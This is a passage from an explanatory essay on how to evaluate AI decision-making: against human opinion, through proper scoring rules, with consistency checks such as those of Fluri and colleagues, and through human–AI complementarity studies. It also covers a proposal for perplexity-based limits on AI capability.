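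The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates, but this is weaker evidence than the medians. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people who had less education, and the gap between men and women was even smaller. These differences are statistically significant partly because the researchers simulated thousands of comparisons. The human groups clearly differed from each other on only three of the 25 questions.

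Even if a model's judgements matched lay judgements perfectly, that would not settle what is reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, found that models reproduce several patterns in lay judgement, such as giving more weight to common practice than to costs and benefits when judging negligence. He proposes using models as a kind of dictionary of ordinary views. But lawyers have argued for two centuries over whether the reasonable person behaves as people do or as they should. A court may still find it unreasonable to leave a spill for an hour, even if every shop in town does so.

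### Is this share fair?

Fair division is a useful test because there are exact definitions of fairness, even though people disagree about which one to use. A division among four people is proportional if each gets at least a quarter of the total value, by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Often no division of a set of objects meets these conditions, so economists have also defined weaker ones.

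Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, matched each of 150 people with a run of each model and gave the person and the matched runs the same ten questions in the same order. In one question, the participant is one of four pirates sharing a treasure that the participant values at $236, and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to them in total. This share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the treasure, or $59. The participant says whether the share is acceptable. In other versions, participants could keep their share or swap it with another pirate's.

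The seven main models gave the same answer as their human partner 55% to 67% of the time. They matched the most common human answer on 60% to 82% of questions, so comparing them only with the majority answer makes them look more human. Newer and larger models did not match people more often. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent, matched individuals 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was again highest where people agreed with one another, on very small and very large shares.

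Most models were stricter than people. When a share met only one of the weaker conditions, people accepted it about half the time, and the most advanced models almost never did. Han and colleagues point out that a strict model negotiating for someone might reject a deal that its client would have taken.

The swaps show why it can be a mistake to treat every difference between AI and people as a fault in the AI. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, the models took it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. Refusing such a swap helps nobody, and some people may have missed it among the numbers, so the models seem to have done better here. People also sometimes made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. If those people were being generous rather than careless, they showed a good quality that those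 models lacked.

### When common opinion is a bad guide

The argument for matching people's judgments is that nobody else has the authority to say what is acceptable, but people can be prejudiced or badly informed. If most people in a town would deny a kidney to anyone with a criminal record, a model that matched the majority view would copy that prejudice, and one that reproduced the full spread of views would copy it in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Ying and colleagues want evaluators to measure human biases, but they also say that models should not reproduce racial and gender prejudice. Deciding which biases to leave out requires a standard other than what people think.

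People in these studies also formed many of their opinions quickly. The Duke participants spent an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds on 25 questions and a form about themselves, which leaves at most 16 seconds for each legal judgement. Some opinions rest on factual beliefs that may be false. For example, someone might favour the lighter drinker because they think a transplant is more likely to fail in a heavy drinker, and doctors can check whether that is true.

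"Human opinion" also depends on which humans researchers ask. The kidney data come mostly from Western, educated populations and the fairness data from the United States and Canada. Views also change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that models trained on people's moral choices predicted those people's choices less well as time passed. People can even take their views from a machine. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants favoured kidney patients with a longer life expectancy after receiving a fake AI assessment that said they would care more about life expectancy. If people consult models before researchers survey them, a close match between the models' answers and theirs may partly reflect the models' influence.

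It's also unclear which opinion to collect. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) found that people may judge a person, an AI system in the same situation and the system's designers differently. So the decision people would make themselves may differ from the one they would accept from a machine.

### Other sources of authority

One alternative is people's considered judgement, meaning what they think once they know the relevant facts, have heard the opposing arguments and have had time to reflect. An evaluator would brief a representative group, let its members discuss the cases, and compare the model's decisions with their final answers. Asking again some weeks later would show which answers were stable. This method deals with haste and ignorance better than with prejudice, which can survive a discussion. Whoever writes the briefing also has a lot of influence over the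 answers. The method is expensive, so it suits a few hundred important cases better than a large benchmark.

Another standard is whether the model follows expert procedure. A transplant committee has no special knowledge of how much a child's need for a parent should count, but it knows which medical facts matter and can have rules about what to consider. An evaluator would check whether the model followed those rules by using every permitted factor, ignoring the forbidden ones, giving reasons that a committee member could verify, and referring close cases to the committee. Changing only a forbidden detail, such as a patient's religion, should never change the recommendation. A model could pass all these tests even if the procedure itself were bad.

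Under democratic choice, the public or its representatives settle the disputed question and the model must follow the result. Dickerson makes a similar point in the Penn State release, saying that people recognise when there is no single right answer and use open debate to account for that in how they allocate things. An evaluator would check whether the model follows the adopted rule, including when the rule is unpopular. Britain is doing this for driverless cars, since Parliament must approve the safety principles. Majorities can adopt unjust rules, so this standard needs legal limits, and no rule covers every case.

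The same decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose 60% of people in a quick survey would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, but only 45% would after hearing how long the older one has waited, and the law requires allocation by waiting time. A model that picks the younger patient matches common opinion but fails the other standards. For organs, the law seems the better standard, because patients need to know the rule in advance and be able to challenge it. Common opinion is the right standard for a model whose job is to predict what the public thinks. Elsewhere, a sharp difference between a model's decisions and what most people would accept is a useful warning sign, and someone should find out the reason for it.

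*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that no standard of this kind is enough when someone's life or liberty is at stake. Respect for human dignity, on this view, requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine chose correctly. An evaluator who accepted this would have to check whether a person had really considered the case and would take responsibility for the result. A doctor who approved every recommendation in a few seconds would fail that test, however good the recommendations were.

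## Can decisions be judged without comparing them with people?

Many decisions can be judged by their outcomes, without comparing them with what a person would have decided. If a model predicts that a pump will fail this month, evaluators can check at the end of the month whether it did. Sometimes the outcome comes too late to be useful or never shows whether the decision was right. A hospital may never learn, for example, whether it gave a kidney to the right patient. In such cases, evaluators can still test whether the model's decisions contradict each other.

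### Rewarding honest confidence

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a 30% forecast was good, because the event could easily happen or not. Evaluators therefore look at many forecasts together. A system is well calibrated if events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose 100 of a plant's 1,000 valves will fail this year. A model that gives every valve a 10% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help decide which valves to replace. Another model gives 200 valves a 50% chance, and 100 of them fail. It gives the other 800 a 0% chance, and none fail. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and it is much more useful.

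The two models differ in their Brier score, the average squared error that ForecastBench uses. The first scores 0.09 and the second 0.05, where lower is better.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. The term (*p* − *q*)² is a penalty for stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

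Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the score were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better, someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect to score 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Developers train and choose models by their scores, so under this rule they would end up with models that exaggerate.

### Knowing when to pass a case on

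A model's confidence matters most when someone else can take over the hard cases. Decision models are built for this, and return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. For example, a decision model might assign probabilities to the billing, technical and accounts teams when a customer complains about failed payments, and software then forwards the complaint.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares them in its Decision Index, whose scores don't depend on how well people do. Version 2.1, from November 2026, combines six tests. The largest, with 30% of the weight, covers 1,500 documents such as CVs, invoices and research papers, and treats the 15 answers about each document as one decision. The others cover judgements about workplace documents, when to use a software tool, factual knowledge, hard academic questions, and whether an answer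 stays the same after rewording.

On five of the six tests, each question earns

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 99.5 points and a wrong one 9.5. At 50%, they earn 87.5 and 37.5. A model that is right 90% of the time does best by stating 90%, which earns 90.5 points on average. Stating 100% would earn 90, and stating 60% would earn 86.

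The formula measures how useful a model is to someone who acts on its answer only above some level of confidence and otherwise sends the case elsewhere. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong one nothing, and passing a case on 100*t*, where *t* is the confidence threshold. If a specialist's help is worth 80 points, it makes sense to use the model's answer only when its confidence is above 80%. Averaging the payoff over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

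100*cp* + 50(1 − *p*²)

which equals the index's formula whether *c* is 1 or 0.

This can put a less accurate model ahead. Suppose that out of 100 cases, Model A is right in 80 but gives every answer a confidence of 100%. Model B is right in 75. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 100%, and all of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 50%, and half of them are right.

| | Average over all thresholds | Passing on is worth 20 | Passing on is worth 95 |
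|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 81.25 | 75 | 97.5 |

Model B ranks higher on the index because its uncertainty is informative. But a company should choose B only if passing a case on is worth more than 60 points to it. A hospital with specialists on site should probably choose B, while a firm with nobody to pass cases to should choose A. The index weights all thresholds equally, which suits a general ranking but may not match any particular buyer's priorities.

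The index has no human baseline, but it still depends on people, because somebody had to decide which judgement about a workplace document was right. Where experts disagree, the answer key has the same weakness as Ng's scratch labels.

### The same question in other words

The sixth test in the index measures symmetry, which is whether a decision stays the same when the options change order or wording, or when the question is negated. If the model's most probable option changes between versions, the question scores 0. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis converts each probability into a distance above chance, (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*) for *K* options, and subtracts the range of these distances from 1. If a model gives the same option 90% in one version of a yes-or-no question and 80% in another, the distances are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8.

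A model can get full marks on this test by giving the same wrong answer every time. But the test needs no answer key, so evaluators can use the same idea where none exists.

### Checking decisions nobody can grade

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in a system that knows more than they do. A consistency check compares a model's answers to questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the football World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check does not show which.

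Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where engines are far better than people but the rules imply facts that any amateur can verify. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. Swapping the two sides' positions should make no difference to the player whose turn it is. Rotating the board should not change the rating either, if there are no pawns and castling is not possible. Playing the move that Leela recommends should leave the rating almost unchanged, because the rating already assumes best play.

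| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Most of the small differences are harmless, and the board rotations used artificial positions that seldom occur in real games. But some failures were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White force checkmate, so Leela's estimate then fell to 0%. An amateur who could never beat Leela could see from those two numbers that it had made a mistake.

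Eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers bred new positions from those that had caused the largest differences, they found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. As with KataGo's lost rings, superhuman average performance hid rare mistakes that people could find by looking for them deliberately.

### Forecasts that don't add up

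Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events whose outcomes nobody could yet check. They used 380 questions in 1,220 versions and scored the size of each violation from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
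| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A record or running total never moves backwards over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the chance that A and B happen together. Fluri and colleagues thought GPT-4's poor result on this check might mean that more complicated checks would keep exposing mistakes as models improved. That may be right, but this check also had a stricter threshold. They took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to reach 0.2. The figures in the last row are therefore not comparable with the others.

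Contradictory probabilities can cost money. Suppose a model gives a valve a 30% chance of failing and an 80% chance of not failing, and trades on those figures. It would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the valve fails, and $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost it $110 and pay exactly $100 between them, whether or not the valve fails. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of a decision model's probabilities, notes that anyone whose probabilities break the axioms of probability is exposed to a sure loss.

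Improving a model on one consistency check can leave it worse on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, it less often broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule showed no clear change. A developer who trains a model on published checks could therefore get a good score without making the model's beliefs consistent overall.

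### Bail without outcomes

Consistency checks also work for bail decisions, where nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Whatever the right decision is, a worse criminal record should not make a defendant more likely to get bail.

Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing the number of past crimes or the seriousness of the current charge. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse version. The rate was much lower than in forecasting, probably because each record had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule.

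In another legal test, a model that predicts human rights violations almost always gave the same verdict after the researchers reworded a random fact in a case. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" verdicts. So a check's results depend heavily on what the evaluator chooses to test, and a low failure rate on randomly chosen tests is weak reassurance.

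### Newer models are more coherent

The language models in those tests are more than three years old, and stronger ones contradict themselves much less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.6 on whether to screen patients for kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way social science experiments would turn out. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per field, some for a probability and others for a decision.

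If a model acts on a single belief about a case, its degree of belief should be enough to predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One directly stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

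They also put the same decision in different forms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how to construct these forms from one break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 20%, a model might have to decide whether to pay 100 to prevent a loss of 500, buy insurance that costs 100 and pays out 500, or stake 100 on a bet that would win 400. Anyone who cares only about the average result should accept all three when the chance of the loss, payout or win is above 20%, and refuse all three when it is below. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept the equivalent decision in another form. This effect was mostly absent in the strongest models.

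A single model can give different probabilities for the same case in different runs. In two of the less capable models, about half of this variation came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A hospital that ran such a model twice on the same case could get noticeably different answers, which is a reason to average several runs.

A stated probability can also leave out information that affects the model's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 40 of them. If those 40 have the disease more often than the other 60, the model used information that its 30% leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this in four medical tasks and found that every model's stated probabilities left out some of this information in every task.

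Taking a model's decision into account as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only about 5 to 6% for the better models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. But models that passed this check did not necessarily give consistent probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues compared a patient's overall risk with the average of the risks under each possible test result, the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical model trained on patient data.

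Models can also contradict themselves in proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that even leading models often wrote proofs containing a step that they rejected when asked about that step alone. This is encouraging, because a model that can recognise its own mistake can be used to check its work.

### A decision model under pressure

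Jev, a decision model made by the company TypeSafe, gives fast judgements for other software to act on. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, collected 41,500 of its responses to problems that psychologists use to reveal human biases.

In the most famous of these, Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more likely than the job alone, yet people often choose it. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses. When the researchers changed the details of the story, it chose wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

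Those are 500 repeats of one question, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 500 different questions would be. A follow-up with 30 new stories is more informative. Jev was wrong in 54% of its responses. It was always right on eleven stories and always wrong on nine. On two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev may have seen the famous version during training, though the study does not establish this.

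An irrelevant number also affected Jev's judgement. Jev had to recommend a sentence for the same shoplifting case after reading the sum of two dice. Its average recommendation was 0.30 months (about nine days) longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, the same two numbers made a difference of 2.53 months. Jev therefore did very well by a human standard, although the comparison is rough because it could choose only between 3 and 9 months. It still failed by a normative standard, because the dice should not have affected the sentence at all.

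Some of Jev's biases would not show up in a test that recorded only its choices. In one problem, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability it gave the risky option by 34 percentage points, but it still chose the safe option in 97% of responses. Such shifts can change what happens to people. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of software that handles a customer's request automatically when confidence is at least 80%. If a change of wording lowers confidence from 83% to 77%, the software sends the customer to a human agent, although Jev's preferred answer is the same.

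### Trusting experts and betting on algorithms

People often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models share this distrust in what they say and in what they choose.

In mid-2024, researchers asked eight AI models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks. Every model trusted the expert more on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet on which would do better next time. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were the more accurate one equally often. A model that followed the record would have bet on the algorithm half the time. When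 the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the models saw no track records when they rated their trust. Someone could reasonably trust doctors in general and still bet on an algorithm that has done better. But many models also bet on the algorithm when the expert had the better record, which neither their stated trust nor the evidence they were shown could justify.

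The pattern did not hold when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average difference in trust was close to zero, the models were much better at betting on the option with the stronger record, and the remaining mismatch was slight and in the opposite direction. The original finding is therefore a poor guide to current models, but the method is still useful. A company that plans to let a model choose between a specialist and another program should test the model's choices, because they may differ from its answers about whom it trusts.

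### Consistent and wrong

Fluri and colleagues' checks can prove that a system has made a mistake somewhere, but they accept that passing the checks does not make it trustworthy. Passing proves very little, because a system can do it by treating every case the same way. A chess engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all of their chess checks and be useless. Similarly, a bail model that jailed everyone would never favour a defendant with a worse record over one with a better record.

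People's judgements are inconsistent too, so a model that contradicts itself on 5% of cases may still be the best decision-maker available. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding faults than for choosing who should make the decisions, which requires data on outcomes.

Evaluators also have to choose which outcomes to count. If New York's bail law had covered violent crime as well as missed court dates, someone would have had to decide how many missed dates are as bad as one assault. The Brier score provides no way to decide this, and neither does the Decision Index, which gives every wrong answer the same value before taking confidence into account.

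Even the rules of rational choice are partly in dispute. The research group Epoch AI publishes results from DTBench, a test of reasoning about decisions that reveal how similar decision-makers, such as copies of oneself, will behave. Of its 537 questions, 407 have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, and Epoch AI leaves them out of the accuracy score. It seems right to score a system against a normative standard only where the theory gives an answer.

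Under these standards, people therefore still choose which outcomes count, how serious each mistake is and which contradictions matter, even though human performance is no longer the score to beat. A system can be far better than people at the task without making those choices for them.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human capability, using a measure with no human baseline. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

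The measure they suggest is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

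(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Like the Brier score, perplexity rewards honest probabilities, and the words in the text serve as the correct answers.

Perplexity is a poor way to judge decisions, because a model could predict text extremely well on average and still give dangerous advice about a pump. It is more useful as a gauge of general progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes the view that it is much better than limiting computing power alone, since AI companies keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

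But no point on the perplexity scale marks where human ability ends, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model exceeds people. OpenAI's leaders would instead base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible basis, but someone would have to measure people's ability to monitor models separately and then convert the result into a perplexity figure. According to Constantin, their proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

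Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the measure excellent for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after it has learned to predict text. He is more doubtful about using it as the basis for a limit, and thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. The measure covers only the first stage of training, so a model can become more capable through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code, without any change in the figure.

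In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studies models whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that among reasoning models with the same perplexity, general capability still grew 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress even less, because companies under a cap would have a reason to put more effort into other ways of improving their models, and none of the companies in Ivanov's data were under one.

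## Do people and machines decide better together because they differ?

A person monitoring a model helps only if they can catch mistakes that the model misses, so it helps if the two make different mistakes. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a machine together do better than either does alone.

### How much there is to gain

Suppose the two decision-makers in the earlier example, each 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, are an engineer and a model. If someone picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, the pair would be wrong only when both were wrong. The highest accuracy the pair could reach is therefore 94.5% if they share 55 errors and 99% if they share 10.

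Reaching the ceiling requires choosing the right answer in every case where only the person or only the machine is right. The table shows what happens when the choice is less reliable.

| Shared errors | Cases where only one is right | Choice always right | Right 75% of the time | Right 50% | Right 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 55 | 90 | 94.5% | 92.3% | 90% | 87.8% |
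| 10 | 180 | 99% | 94.5% | 90% | 85.5% |

Tossing a coin wastes the whole advantage, and a poor choice does more harm the more the two differ.

Combining their decisions to beat the better of the two is harder when one is clearly more accurate. If the model is 90% accurate, the engineer is 80% accurate, and their errors are unrelated, then out of 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 180 and only the engineer is right in 80. Always following the model gives 90% accuracy. To beat that, someone has to choose correctly in more than 180 of the 260 cases where they disagree, or about 69%.

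Choosing between a person's answer and a machine's can't improve on the machine's score if the machine is right whenever the person is. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and groups of physicians diagnosed 40 cases. A group counted as right on a case if most of its diagnoses were correct. Before seeing the model's answers, the senior physicians were right on 23 cases and the model on 36, including all 23 of theirs. Choosing between their answers could therefore give at most 36 correct diagnoses, the model's own score. With the model's help, the senior physicians reached 33. One of those was a case that neither they nor the model had solved before, so people can occasionally get past the limits of choosing by finding a new answer.

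### Knowing whom to trust

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that trusting whoever is more confident can go wrong even when everyone's confidence is perfectly calibrated. They consider yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that turns several forecasts into one answer, such as averaging them. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster, which is a low bar. The theorem is that every reliable rule follows the same forecaster every time, unless another forecaster is completely certain.

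An example with 100 pumps shows how a sensible rule fails.

| Pumps | Engineer's chance of failure | Model's chance of failure | Pumps that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The engineer and the model each give 50 of the 100 pumps an 80% chance of failing, and 40 of those fail. Each gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of those fail. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and if they predict failure whenever the chance is above 50%, each makes 30 mistakes. But they disagree about 20 pumps, none of which fail, so an 80% forecast is always wrong when the other forecaster disagrees, even though it is right four times in five overall. A manager who follows the more confident of the two will predict failure for all 20 disputed pumps and make 40 mistakes in total. Averaging the forecasts gives those pumps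 a 60% chance of failing and leads to the same result.

Someone who had kept a record of both sets of forecasts would notice that the pumps they disagree about never fail. Predicting no failure for those pumps would cut the mistakes to 20, fewer than either forecaster makes alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations need either independent forecasts or this kind of knowledge about how the forecasts relate to the outcomes.

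The exception for certainty suggests a safe division of work, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A calibrated forecaster is always right when it is 100% confident, so overrides made with that confidence can do no harm. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the arrangement is less safe in practice, such as in a hospital, than under the theorem's assumptions.

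### How well real teams do

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

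On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against teams, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment may have been partly lucky. The results also varied widely around the average.

| Kind of experiment | Team compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
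|---|---|
| People alone beat AI alone | 0.46 |
| AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| Participants chose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Participants created something, such as a text or picture | 0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference on average.

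In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. When participants classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%.

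A rough calculation, which assumes that people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, supports the suggestion. When participants and the AI disagreed about a hotel review, participants made the right choice about 60% of the time, but they needed 69% to beat the AI. People who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's. When the disagreement was about a bird, participants made the right choice about 86% of the time and needed only 61% to beat their own score without the AI.

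Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, such as language models, and almost entirely new studies. In their October 2026 data (1,955 results from 420 papers), teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the second gap to −0.20. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

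AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, which the researchers plan to keep updating. The researchers had a model from another company recheck 30 papers, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different companies can make the same errors, and their own checks were small.

A more basic problem is that only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of how the AI performed alone. The others can show that people did better with AI, but not whether the AI did better with people.

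### Practice, feedback and separate judgements

These experiments may have given people little chance to learn whom to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). Participants typically attended one session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any condition in which participants learned the outcome.

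Teams tended to do better when participants received feedback (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without it). The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, *g* was 0.30, while with explanations alone it was −0.31. Explanations plausibly help only people who can find out which ones go with right answers. But the positive figures are too uncertain to rule out zero gain, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. An experiment that did so would cost little and would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether feedback helps.

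Another approach is to collect the person's and the machine's answers separately and combine them with a formula. Berger and colleagues note that combined independent judgements are often more accurate than either the person's or the machine's alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups of both people and AI diagnosed written medical cases most accurately. The doctor's opinion remains useful in such a group because the AI has not influenced it.

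Doctors who are only given access to a model often gain less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of what it could have contributed did not make it into the final answers.

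In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI advice led individual physicians to correct between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but it sometimes led them to abandon right ones. For a good doctor, even a small effect of the second kind can matter. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases and corrects 40% of the rest with the AI's help would gain 8 percentage points, but abandoning one in ten right diagnoses would cancel that gain.

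### The most accurate model may not be the best partner

A person who works with a model has to decide when to rely on it, so where the model makes mistakes matters as well as how many it makes. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to tennis, where the best singles player is not necessarily the best doubles partner.

In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case without help. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the case costs λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability *a*. A rational person will accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

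*a* − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is always right, effort deducts half a point, and a mistake deducts one point, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the answer, so the AI's accuracy has no effect on the result.

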